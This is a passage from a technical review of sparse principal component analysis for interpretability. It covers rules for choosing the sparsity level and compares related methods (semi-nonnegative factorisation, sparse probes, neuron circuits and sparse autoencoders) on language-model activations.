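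The loadings can also mislead. All four neurons correlate positively, yet the second component, (−0.18, 0, 0.56, 0.81), has a negative loading on neuron 1, a legal neuron. The loading is negative only because removing the first component also removed part of what the legal and number neurons had in common, which left a negative covariance between neurons 1 and 3. A reader who saw only the loadings could wrongly conclude that the component represents numbers in the absence of legal text.

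## Choosing the strength of the sparsity constraint

The variance of the best sparse component never falls when k rises, so choosing k to maximise variance alone always gives ordinary PCA. Statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing a smaller k, but they tested most of these on datasets with at most a hundred observations, and some behave quite differently on a hundred thousand tokens.

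### Setting k or setting a penalty

The truncated power method and the exact solvers take the cardinality k as an input. Penalised methods take a penalty λ instead, and the cardinality is known only after fitting. Setting k to 10 selects ten neurons in any layer, whereas the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. In the elastic-net regression, multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 and leaves the best weights unchanged, so λ₁ must be 100 times larger to produce the same component. In Shen and Huang's factorisation, γ must be 10 times larger. A fixed penalty therefore tends to select more neurons in layers with larger activations.

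One remedy is to state the penalty as a fraction of the smallest value that sets every loading to zero. Gu, de Schipper and Van Deun (2019), in *Variable Selection in the Regularized Simultaneous Component Analysis Method for Multi-Source Data*, used that value as the largest penalty in their grid. This removes the units, but the same fraction can still give different cardinalities in different layers. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues note that LARS-EN, a common algorithm for the elastic-net regression, lets the analyst fix the number of nonzero weights in advance.

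The neurons selected at a small k may not be selected at a larger k. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 1.1 and correlates with nothing, while two others each have a variance of 1 and correlate with each other at 0.8. The best component at k = 1 is the isolated neuron, but the best component at k = 2 combines the other two and has a variance of 1.8. The analyst therefore has to refit at each k instead of dropping neurons from a larger component.

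### A bend in the curve or a fixed tolerance

The simplest rule is to plot explained variance against k and stop where the curve flattens. The convex hull method makes this precise by drawing the upper boundary of the plotted points and selecting the point on it where the gain per extra loading drops most sharply. In the four-neuron example, the second neuron adds 20 percentage points and the remaining two add about 6 each, so the method gives k = 2. *Model selection techniques for sparse weight-based principal component analysis* (de Schipper and Van Deun, 2021) compares this method with other rules.

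Many curves have no such corner. If explained variance grows in proportion to √k, a plot up to k = 10 has the same shape as a plot up to k = 1,000, so the apparent bend moves if the axis is extended.

With a fixed tolerance, the analyst can choose k without having to judge the shape of the curve by eye, by keeping the smallest k at which the sparse component explains, say, 90% as much variance as PCA. Merola and Chen's method applies such a tolerance during fitting. But there is no theoretical basis for choosing the tolerance, and the resulting k depends heavily on how explained variance is defined. If the neurons are perfectly correlated and have equal variances, k is one neuron when explained variance is measured by regressing the activations on the component, but 90% of the neurons when it is measured by the component's own variance.

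### Cross-validation

Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie choose the L1 limit by cross-validation. They hide a random tenth of the individual entries of the data matrix, fit the factorisation to the rest, and predict the hidden entries. They do this ten times with different entries and choose the limit with the lowest total error.

De Schipper and Van Deun hold out whole observations instead. For each held-out observation and each variable, their procedure computes the component scores without that variable, so that it can't predict itself, then uses the variable's loading to predict its value. The basic rule chooses the penalty with the lowest mean squared error, but it tends to keep too many variables. The one-standard-error rule therefore chooses the sparsest model whose error is within one standard error of that minimum.

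If the analyst treats tokens as independent and holds out individual entries or tokens at random, other tokens from the same article remain in the fit, which makes the test too easy.

### Why held-out error favours dense components

Sparsity can reduce held-out error when data are scarce, because removing a badly estimated loading removes noise. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues cite a formula for how close the estimated PC1 comes to the true one in large samples:

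squared cosine = (ω² − c)/(ω² + cω)

Here c is the number of variables divided by the number of independent observations, and ω is the strength of the signal along PC1 relative to the noise in every direction. If ω² is smaller than c, the squared cosine is zero. For 3,072 neurons, each with variance 1, ω is about 161 if PC1 explains 5% of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. The squared cosine is then 0.84 with 100 observations and 0.9998 with 100,000.

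With 100,000 observations, the dense component is therefore almost exactly right, and setting loadings to zero usually increases the held-out error. The one-standard-error rule delays this result but does not prevent it, because the standard error also shrinks as the data grow. Held-out error can still reveal overfitting, but it does not determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of nonzero loadings, so the analyst has to decide that separately.

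Guerra-Urzola and colleagues' analysis of a personality questionnaire shows why explained variance can't be used to measure interpretability. The data were 500 people's answers to 240 items, 48 for each of five traits. The researchers gave every method the same total number of nonzero coefficients. GPower, a power method with an L1 penalty, explained 22% of the variance but almost entirely left out the items on neuroticism. Shen and Huang's factorisation explained 18%, and its components matched the traits better. The elastic-net regression explained only 13%, so a number of nonzero coefficients that suits one method may not suit another.

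### Information criteria and the index of sparseness

Information criteria add a charge for each nonzero loading to a measure of the error. De Schipper and Van Deun give this version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for n observations:

BIC = (residual variance of the sparse components)/(residual variance of PCA) + (number of nonzero loadings) × log(n)/n

The analyst chooses the sparsity with the lowest BIC. The index of sparseness needs no sample size. In the form that Guerra-Urzola and colleagues use, it is

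index = (explained variance of PCA) × (explained variance of the sparse components) × (share of loadings that are zero)

and the analyst chooses the highest value. (De Schipper and Van Deun's printed formula uses the share of nonzero weights, but that must be a slip, because they also say that the index increases with sparseness.)

For a single component in the four-neuron example, the two rules give these values:

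| k | Index of sparseness | BIC, n = 10 | BIC, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.88 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.18 |

The index selects the two legal neurons. With the same covariances, BIC selects those two at n = 10 but all four neurons at n = 100, because its penalty per loading falls from 0.23 to 0.046. With 100,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.0001. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so n could instead be the number of documents. With 1,000 documents, the penalty would be 60 times larger than with 100,000 tokens, though this correction is rough and not derived.

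In wide layers, the index also often favors too many nonzero weights to read as a list. With 3,072 neurons, going from k = 10 to k = 11 reduces the share of zeros by about 0.03%, so the index rises if the relative increase in explained variance is any larger than that. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues applied the index to three components of a gene dataset with 43,893 variables. The resulting solution set 97% of the weights to zero and lost only one percentage point of explained variance (31% against 32%), but it still had 4,323 nonzero weights.

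### Stability under resampling

Stability selection tests whether a model selects the same variables when the data change slightly. In the version described in *Stable biomarker discovery in multi-omics data via canonical correlation analysis*, the analyst repeatedly draws a subsample, fits models at a range of sparsity levels, and records how often each variable is selected at each level. They then keep the variables selected in, say, 90% of the fits.

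A single fit can give a very misleading impression of certainty. *Variable selection for inferential models with relatively high-dimensional data* compares several regression methods. One of them, SCAD, selected 19 variables, but only 3 were more than 90% stable. Another method selected 3 variables, all of which were more than 90% stable.

Stability can also mislead. A coordinate with massive activations will appear in nearly every fit, even if it detects only the first token. Long lists also overlap by chance. Two random sets of 1,024 neurons from a layer of 3,072 share a third of their members on average, while two random sets of ten usually share none. At k = p, the overlap is uninformative because every fit includes all the neurons.

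### What comparisons of the rules found

The two main comparisons found different rules to be best. Gu and colleagues simulated 240 datasets with 20 or 80 observations of 50 or 150 variables, and another 80 datasets with 20 observations of 200 variables. They made the true loadings sparse and added noise that accounted for 0.5% or 30% of the variance. Cross-validation kept too many loadings, even with the one-standard-error rule. BIC kept too few, as did Bolasso, which retained a loading only if it was nonzero in all 50 resampled fits. Stability selection identified the loadings best, but Gu and colleagues had set it to use the true number of nonzero loadings. They therefore recommend the index of sparseness, which came second without using that number.

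De Schipper and Van Deun made the weights sparse instead. They simulated 600 datasets with 25, 50 or 100 observations of 50 variables and three components. Cross-validation again found nearly all the nonzero weights but few of the zeros. The index, BIC and the convex hull method based on explained variance did the opposite. Only cross-validation with the one-standard-error rule recovered both the zero and nonzero weights well.

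They also simulated 400 datasets with two blocks of 25 variables. Of the three true components, one used both blocks and the other two used only one block each. The table shows how often each rule found the shared component and how often it kept both of the others within their own blocks. The ranges cover eight combinations of sample size, sparsity and noise.

| Rule | Found the shared component | Kept the other two separate |
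|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, lowest error | 96–100% | 0–8% |
| Cross-validation, one standard error | 78–100% | 70–98% |
| BIC | 12–82% | 96–100% |
| Convex hull, cross-validated error | 46–94% | 70–92% |
| Convex hull, explained variance | 38–96% | 68–100% |
| Index of sparseness | 52–96% | 46–100% |

De Schipper and Van Deun attribute the difference from earlier results to the role of the weights. When variables are correlated, a few weights can be enough to recover a component's scores, so a rule that trades fit against the number of weights drops variables that belong to the component. Similarly, a list of neurons that predicts a signal well may omit some of the neurons that carry it.

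Guerra-Urzola and colleagues ran much larger simulations, with 10,800 datasets for each of three types of sparse structure, but they gave every method the true sparsity and number of components. Their results therefore compare fitting methods, not tuning rules. None of these studies used data resembling a layer with thousands of neurons and a hundred thousand correlated tokens. BIC gave solutions that were too sparse in both comparisons, but it could easily give solutions that are too dense for such a layer.

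### Choosing the number of components and k together

Four nonzero loadings can form one component of four neurons or two components of two neurons each. In the four-neuron example, the two smaller components explain 85% of the variance, compared with 57.7% for the single larger one, and they also keep the subjects separate. An analyst who uses only one component will see a benefit from raising k, but that benefit disappears once a second component is available.

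Two analyses of the same real data, 20 measurements on 21 samples of salted herring, chose the sparsity differently. Gu and colleagues used four components and the index of sparseness, which left 44 nonzero loadings, or 11 per component. De Schipper and Van Deun used six components and cross-validation with the one-standard-error rule, which left 34 nonzero weights, or fewer than six per component. Their solution explained 93.9% of the variance, against 94% for ordinary PCA. The methods differ in other respects, but De Schipper and Van Deun probably had fewer nonzero weights per component partly because they used more components.

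De Schipper and Van Deun chose the number of components first and the penalties afterwards, to save computation. Gu and colleagues suggest that one might use the index of sparseness to choose both at once. This requires an upper limit on the number of components, because without one, tuning would return the original list of neurons. If every neuron is its own component, both explained variances are 100% and the share of zeros is 1 − 1/p, which is the highest possible value of the index.

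For activations, it is more practical to try a few numbers of components, such as 4, 8 and 16, with the same range of k for each. Comparing settings with the same total number of nonzero loadings shows whether adding a component explains more variance than allowing more loadings per component. Chen and Rohe's method simplifies the search because one limit covers all the components, and they report that its results vary less with the setting than those of other methods. Under a shared limit, components can have different numbers of nonzero loadings, so the analyst should report the number for each.

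### A procedure for activations

1. Divide the documents, not the tokens, into a fitting set, a selection set and a test set.
2. For each number of components, fit k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the longest list that someone would be willing to read.
3. Measure explained variance on the selection documents, for the sparse components and for the same number of ordinary ones, and plot both against k.
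4. Refit each setting on random halves of the fitting documents. Match the components between fits by the cosine of their loadings, ignoring signs, and record the share of neurons that matched components have in common.
5. Keep the smallest k that meets tolerances for explained variance and overlap, both of which the analyst should set before looking at the results.
6. Measure the chosen setting once on the test documents.

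Splitting by document matters because correlated tokens carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If each document supplies 50 tokens and the squared scores within a document correlate at 0.1, the variance of their average is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times that for independent tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens then estimates the average about as precisely as 17,000 independent ones.

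Doubling k at each step covers a wide range with few fits and concentrates them on short lists. The refits also take less compute than they appear to, because the compute-heavy pass over the tokens happens only once. The analyst can divide the fitting documents into 20 groups, store the sums and cross-products of the activations for each group, and add up the stored values from ten randomly chosen groups for each refit.

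Step 3 needs care when the neurons are standardised. When explained variance is measured by projection, d components with k loadings each can explain at most dk/p of the variance, because they can't reconstruct a neuron that is not on any component's list. Eight components of 16 neurons each can therefore explain at most 4.2% of the variance in a layer with 3,072 neurons, even if their scores predict the unlisted neurons well. A tolerance based on projection would require long lists. Regression is the better measure for choosing k, with the coefficients estimated on the fitting documents, but the analyst should also report the projection figure.

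The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe eight components of a layer with 3,072 standardised neurons, where ordinary PCA explains 30% of the variance on the selection documents.

| k | Explained by projection | Explained by regression | Regression figure as a share of PCA's | Neurons in common between refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.1% | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 14.1% | 47% | 64% |
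| 4 | 0.8% | 18.0% | 60% | 71% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 22.5% | 75% | 83% |
| 16 | 2.0% | 25.2% | 84% | 86% |
| 32 | 3.3% | 27.0% | 90% | 78% |
| 64 | 5.5% | 28.2% | 94% | 70% |

Suppose the analyst requires at least 80% of PCA's explained variance and at least 80% overlap between the neuron lists from different fits. At k = 8 the lists are stable, but the components explain too little variance. At k = 16 both requirements are met. At k = 32 the components explain more variance, but fewer than 80% of the neurons reappear in a refit. The analyst would therefore choose 16, or a value between 8 and 16 if a further fit shows that it also passes. If the variance requirement were 75%, the analyst would choose 8, so a report should state the tolerances along with k. If no k passes, the layer may not have short, stable lists, and loosening the tolerances until some k passes would hide that.

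In the software manual *Package 'sparsepca'*, Erichson, Zheng and Aravkin also recommend recording the preprocessing, relative penalties and convergence settings. They warn that sparsity alone does not guarantee stable selection, and that two fits can give the same reconstruction but differ in signs or choice of axes.

### Signs of too much or too little sparsity

| Observation | Likely explanation |
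|---|---|
| Most components are single neurons with high variance | k is too small |
| Two components have different neurons but nearly the same scores | k is too small and has split one group |
| One more neuron per component raises explained variance sharply | k is too small |
| Many loadings are tiny, and removing them barely changes the scores | k is too large |
| Neurons in one component are active on unrelated texts | k is too large, there are too few components, or the neurons are polysemantic |
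| Explained variance rises on the fitting documents but falls on the selection documents | k is too large for the amount of data |
| The last few neurons change between refits | k ends in the middle of a group, or some neurons are nearly interchangeable |

Refits can differ in the last few neurons they select and still produce nearly the same scores. In the four-neuron example at k = 3, small changes in the data determine which number neuron joins the legal pair, so each number neuron appears in about half of the refits and would fail a 90% stability threshold. Two fits with different number neurons share only two of their three neurons, yet their scores correlate at 0.97. The analyst should compare the scores as well as the lists of selected neurons. If the scores agree, the unstable neurons are interchangeable, and the report can name them as alternatives.

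Penalised methods can also divide the loadings unevenly among highly correlated variables. In Hu and Yang's test with ten variables, four followed the same hidden factor and correlated at about 0.98, so they should have had loadings of about 0.5 each. The elastic-net regression gave them 0.59, 0.21, 0.57 and 0.54. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second variable mattered much less than the other three. Refitting the loadings without the penalty would make them nearly equal.

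## Finding small groups of neurons in language models

The rules for choosing k start from a curve of explained variance against k, but nobody seems to have published such a curve for a language model. No study appears to have run sparse PCA in the strict sense, with limited loadings and variance as the objective, on language-model activations. Barez and colleagues review ordinary PCA, independent component analysis, nonnegative matrix factorisation, classical dictionary learning and supervised methods as alternatives to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but not sparse PCA.

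*DUNE* (2026) measures how well PCA and a partly nonnegative factorisation reconstruct activations, but its sparsity penalty applies to the scores, so a component can still load on every neuron. The evidence on components with few neurons therefore comes from studies of related methods. Most of these studies test whether a component matches a concept or changes the model's output, not how much variance it explains.

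### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

The closest relative of sparse PCA is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), which Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied to MLP neurons in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They put the activations of n tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it by a product:

A ≈ ZY, where no entry of Y is negative

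Each column of Z contains one component's loadings, which can have either sign, and each row of Y contains one component's scores. A component can add its pattern of neurons to a token's activation but can't subtract it. Shafran and colleagues chose this constraint because earlier work on images had found that it tends to break data into recognisable parts.

The algorithm alternates between the two matrices:

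1. Fill Z with draws from a normal distribution and Y with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Hold Y fixed and set Z = AY′(YY′ + λI)⁻¹. This is the least-squares solution, with a small λ to keep the inverse stable.
3. In each column of Z, keep a fixed percentage of the entries, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.
4. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by the matching entry of √(([Z′A]₊ + [Z′Z]₋Y) / ([Z′A]₋ + [Z′Z]₊Y)).
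5. Scale each component's scores to unit length, adjust its loadings so that ZY stays the same, and return to step 2.

In step 4, [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M, and [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries. The numerator minus the denominator is Z′A − Z′ZY, which is positive wherever a larger score would reduce the squared error. The update therefore increases those scores and decreases the others. The multiplier is never negative, so no score can become negative.

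Shafran and colleagues kept 1% of the loadings in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and 5% in GPT-2 Small. These models have 14,336, 9,216 and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, respectively, so each component has about 143 nonzero loadings in Llama, 92 in Gemma and 154 in GPT-2 Small. That is still far too many neurons to read as a list.

They fitted 100 to 400 components to 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by GPT-4o-mini. At perhaps 20 tokens per sentence, that is about 4,000 tokens, fewer than the neurons in one Llama layer.

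### How SNMF differs from sparse PCA

SNMF is closely related to the truncated power method. Suppose there is only one component z, the activations are centred, and the scores can have either sign and come from an exact least-squares fit. The scores are then proportional to z′A, and step 2 gives a multiple of AA′z. Since AA′ is n times the covariance matrix, steps 2 and 3 multiply z by the covariance matrix and keep the largest entries, as the truncated power method does.

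If some tokens have the activation (1, 1, −1, −1) and others have (−1, −1, 1, 1), PCA describes them all with one component, whose score is positive for the first group and negative for the second. SNMF needs two components, one for each group, because its scores can't be negative. But each SNMF component then has only one meaning to identify, whereas a principal component may have a clear meaning for scores of one sign and none for scores of the other.

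SNMF also fits all its components together to minimise squared error, instead of choosing each in turn to maximise variance. Its components have no natural order, need not be perpendicular, and can share neurons. Shafran and colleagues don't describe a centring step, so the components have to reproduce the mean activation as well as the variation around it.

Step 3 limits the coefficients that reconstruct the neurons' activations, as in Shen and Huang's factorisation, not the weights that compute a score. A token's score on one component therefore depends on what the other components already explain. Shafran and colleagues avoided this dependence in their tests on new sentences by measuring the cosine between a component's loadings and each token's activation.

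### Detecting concepts

To test whether a component stands for one concept, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe what its highest-scoring texts had in common. From each description they generated five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. They took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token in each sentence, and averaged these values within each group. The concept detection score is the logarithm of the concept average divided by the neutral average. A score of zero means the two averages are equal, and with natural logarithms a score of 0.69 means the concept average is twice the neutral one.

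More than 75% of the SNMF components had positive scores. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 at layer 0 (a ratio of about 20) and 0.48 at layer 31 (a ratio of 1.6). Using more components generally raised the scores, but it lowered them in Gemma's layer 12.

Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF with two kinds of SAE. SNMF did better than small SAEs with 100 components, trained on the same neurons and the same 200 sentences. This is a weak test because SAEs normally train on far more data. Shafran and colleagues say that the small dataset made training unstable, with weak penalties giving overly dense features and strong ones leaving many components that never activated.

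SNMF performed roughly as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and sometimes better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the SNMF components came from sentences written around 20 clear concepts, while the SAE components were a random sample from SAEs trained on broad text.

### Steering the output

For a causal test, Shafran and colleagues added each component to the model's computation while the model continued the words "I think that". They generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the component's best setting.

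SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept. In this test, difference-in-means used 72 sentences of each kind per concept. Shafran and colleagues suggest that its directions pick up unrelated content in the concept sentences.

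The scores are low in absolute terms. SNMF's averages in Llama range from 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2, and at most layers the standard deviation is close to the average or larger, so many components probably have almost no steering effect. In later layers, the descriptions also came from the output tokens that each component promotes, which makes a component likely to steer towards its own description, though this applies to every method compared.

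The comparison leaves out ordinary PCA because earlier studies had found it weaker than SAEs at steering. The comparison therefore can't show whether limiting the loadings helped or whether nonnegative scores alone would have done as well.

### Changing the number of neurons

An appendix experiment comes closest to a sparsity curve. Shafran and colleagues refitted the Llama components with 1%, 5% and 10% of the loadings. The averages were:

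| Test | Layer | 1% (143 neurons) | 5% (717 neurons) | 10% (1,434 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| Detection | 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Detection | 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Detection | 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Detection | 25 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| Detection | 31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Steering | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Steering | 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
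| Steering | 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Steering | 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Steering | 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Shafran and colleagues call 1% optimal on both tests, but the table supports this only for steering. For detection, 10% had the highest average at four of the six layers.

Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between components. If each average covers 100 components, the steering difference between 1% and 5% is no larger than its standard error at four of the five layers. The difference between 1% and 10% at layer 23 is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. Allowing ten times as many neurons did not consistently improve detection and probably made steering slightly worse.

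The experiment did not test below 1%, so it can't show whether 14 neurons would have worked as well as 143. It also did not include a fit with all the loadings, which would have shown what sparsity changes.

Shafran and colleagues don't report the reconstruction error or explained variance for any of these settings, although their algorithm minimises that error. The k/p limit is too weak to estimate the explained variance, because it guarantees only that a component with 1% of the neurons explains at least 1% of the variance that PC1 explains.

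It would be simple to measure how much error sparsity adds by fitting the factorisation with 1% and with 100% of the loadings and comparing the errors on new sentences. Comparing the 1% fit with PCA instead would overstate the effect of sparsity, since the nonnegative scores also increase the error.

### Neurons shared by related concepts

The components for related concepts shared many neurons. Shafran and colleagues marked the neurons with the largest loadings in each component and counted the overlaps. The components for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays. Overlap with randomly chosen components was small.

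They then amplified groups of these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured how the logits of the day names changed. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Only in Monday | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only in Tuesday | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in Wednesday | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
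| Only in Thursday | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Only in Friday | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in Saturday | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Only in Sunday | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The core therefore seems to represent days in general, and the specific neurons seem to select a particular day.

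Some versions of sparse PCA handle this pattern poorly because they allow each neuron to belong to only one component, so the core has to go to a single day or form its own component. Very short lists are also risky if the core neurons have the largest loadings, because cutting the Monday component to ten neurons could then leave a component for days of the week in general.

Shafran and colleagues also looked for such hierarchies on a larger scale. They factorised the loadings again with fewer components, so that each broad component combined several narrow ones. They then checked how many of the ten tokens that each narrow component promoted most were also among the broad component's top 50. The average share was 46% for 93 broad components in Llama, compared with 5% for random pairings, and 37% for 67 broad components in Gemma, compared with 0%.

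*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later used the factorisation to erase knowledge from a model. Its method factorises the MLP activations of each layer, finds the components specific to a concept, and edits the MLP weights to remove them. It also edits the token embeddings. Short lists of neurons help here because the edits can leave most of the layer unchanged.

SNMF may be difficult to scale to larger datasets because it stores a score for every component on every token. *DUNE* fitted its version to a sample of 400,000 tokens to stay within the memory of a graphics processor. Barez and colleagues conclude that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs remain limited.

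### Probes that use only k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text, such as its language, from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses at most k neurons. Unlike SNMF and sparse PCA, sparse probing requires researchers to choose the concept in advance, but it directly measures how many neurons are enough to detect that concept.

The main early study is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023). They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between tokens with and without the property. They then repeatedly trained a probe on the remaining neurons and kept those with the largest coefficients, reducing the number kept, k, from 256 to 1. For small k, they also used a cutting-plane method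 that proves its choice optimal, much like the exact solvers for sparse PCA.

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were active almost only on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on patent documents. Fixing the French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the same test raised the loss by only 0.2%, so the model evidently didn't depend on that neuron alone.

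Other properties needed several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked for neurons that responded to each phrase but not to either word by itself. Many single neurons separated the phrases almost perfectly in the probing data, but responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. One was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three had few other phrases in common.

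Detecting a property took fewer neurons on average in larger models, but this did not hold for every kind of property. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons, while results for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that large models sometimes split a broad property among several neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

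The number of neurons that a probe needs can be misleadingly high or low. A probe for athletes may need several neurons because the model has one for each sport, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. A probe can also miss neurons that carry the concept, because it doesn't need a neuron that duplicates one it already uses. Sparse PCA tends to include these duplicates because it favours correlated neurons. A concept carried by 50 nearly identical neurons might need k = 1 in a probe and k = 50 in sparse PCA.

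High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one feature. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. Yet paper titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated the neuron. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the probing data to affect the score.

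Probe accuracy also doesn't measure variance. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on French tokens and 0 on all others, and one token in 1,000 is French. The neuron detects French perfectly, but its variance is only about 0.001. If the layer's other 3,071 neurons each have variance 1, the French neuron accounts for about 0.00003% of the total, and a sparse PCA on the covariance matrix would almost certainly not select it.

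### Small circuits for a whole behaviour

A probe can use a neuron that doesn't affect the model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the neurons that do, using subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is".

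For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of its effect on the choice of verb. They kept the neurons with the largest products and fixed all the others at their average values. With about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each token position where it was kept), the model's preference for the correct verb was almost the same as with the full network. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

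Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates as neurons to get a comparable result. They think this is because the neurons, unlike the output coordinates, form a privileged basis. This result is a good reason to apply sparse PCA to neurons.

The experiment also shows that a model can keep a behaviour when nearly all its MLP neurons stop varying between sentences. With all but 200 of them fixed at their averages, the model still chose the correct verb. Arora and colleagues did not measure how much of the original variance the remaining 200 neurons had, and it could be very little. The result covers only one grammatical choice in sentences built from four templates.

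### A few coordinates that switch the output language

In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of coordinates that controls which language a model writes in. Earlier studies found that models trained mainly on English represent other languages in an English-like form in their middle layers and convert back to the target language at the end. Zhong and colleagues hypothesise that a few coordinates control this conversion, and that their positions stay the same from the middle layers to the last.

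The method finds these coordinates without any training, from as few as 50 sentences, either with translations or in a single language. Changing the coordinates switched the output language while preserving the meaning. This worked better than earlier methods that changed individual neurons, and it took much less computation.

The result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that one neuron can be enough to detect French. But language is probably unusually easy to detect, because it affects nearly every token of a text. Rarer or more specific concepts may well need more coordinates, as the two-word phrases did.

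Coordinates that keep their positions across layers presumably belong to the residual stream, where each layer adds to the same vector. If so, the small number of coordinates that control language depends as much on the trained model's particular axes as on the concept. An equivalent model with a rotated residual stream would spread that control over many coordinates.

We can't tell from the experiment how much variance these coordinates explain, because an intervention can work on a coordinate that normally varies little if later layers respond strongly to it. The variance also depends on the texts. If they are all in English, these coordinates might vary very little, and sparse PCA could miss them even though changing them would switch the model to another language.

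## Making the components active on few inputs instead

Most of what a language model can represent is irrelevant to any one token. Information about patent law, for example, is of little help in predicting the next word of a French novel. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reflect this by limiting how many components are active on each token.

### Transposing the factorisation

In the approximation X ≈ ZV, sparse PCA penalises the loadings V, while dictionary learning and related methods penalise the scores Z. Transposing the approximation gives X′ ≈ V′Z′, where Z′ takes the position of the loadings. A sparse PCA program given X′ treats the neurons as observations and the tokens as variables, so each component it returns uses only a few tokens.

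The analyst has to centre X before transposing it and switch off the program's own centring, which would subtract each token's average over the neurons. A more serious drawback is that the program finds scores only for the tokens in X and gives no formula for scoring new tokens. Most score-sparse methods for large datasets therefore learn an encoder, a fixed rule that computes the scores from an activation.

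Counting the nonzero entries of Z by token or by component gives the same total. With m components, the average component is therefore active on a fraction L0/m of the tokens. In an SAE with 3,072 components and an L0 of 64, that is 2.1%.

### More features than dimensions

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. If this is right, PCA cannot give each concept its own component, because it returns at most as many components as there are neurons.

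Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each token has exactly one of the features, and all three are equally common. Each neuron has a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is zero, so every direction explains 50% of the variance, and the variance doesn't determine which directions PCA returns. Sparse PCA with k = 1 returns one of the neurons, and both respond to more than one feature. But three components, one along each feature's direction, can reconstruct every activation exactly with only one active per token. Two of these components need both neurons, so a limit of one loading would rule them out.

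Sparsity also makes the scores unique. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three scores leaves the activation unchanged. The scores (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both give the activation (1, 0), and only the preference for few active components singles out the first.

### Sparse component analysis

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain recordings, where one neuron often takes part in several computations. *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (Zimnik, An and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) proposes sparse component analysis (SCA), which looks for components that are active during only part of a task. *Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) explains the method's mathematics in detail.

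The rows of X are now moments in time instead of tokens. Leaving out constant offsets, SCA solves

minimise ‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λ|XU|₁ + η‖VV′ − I‖²

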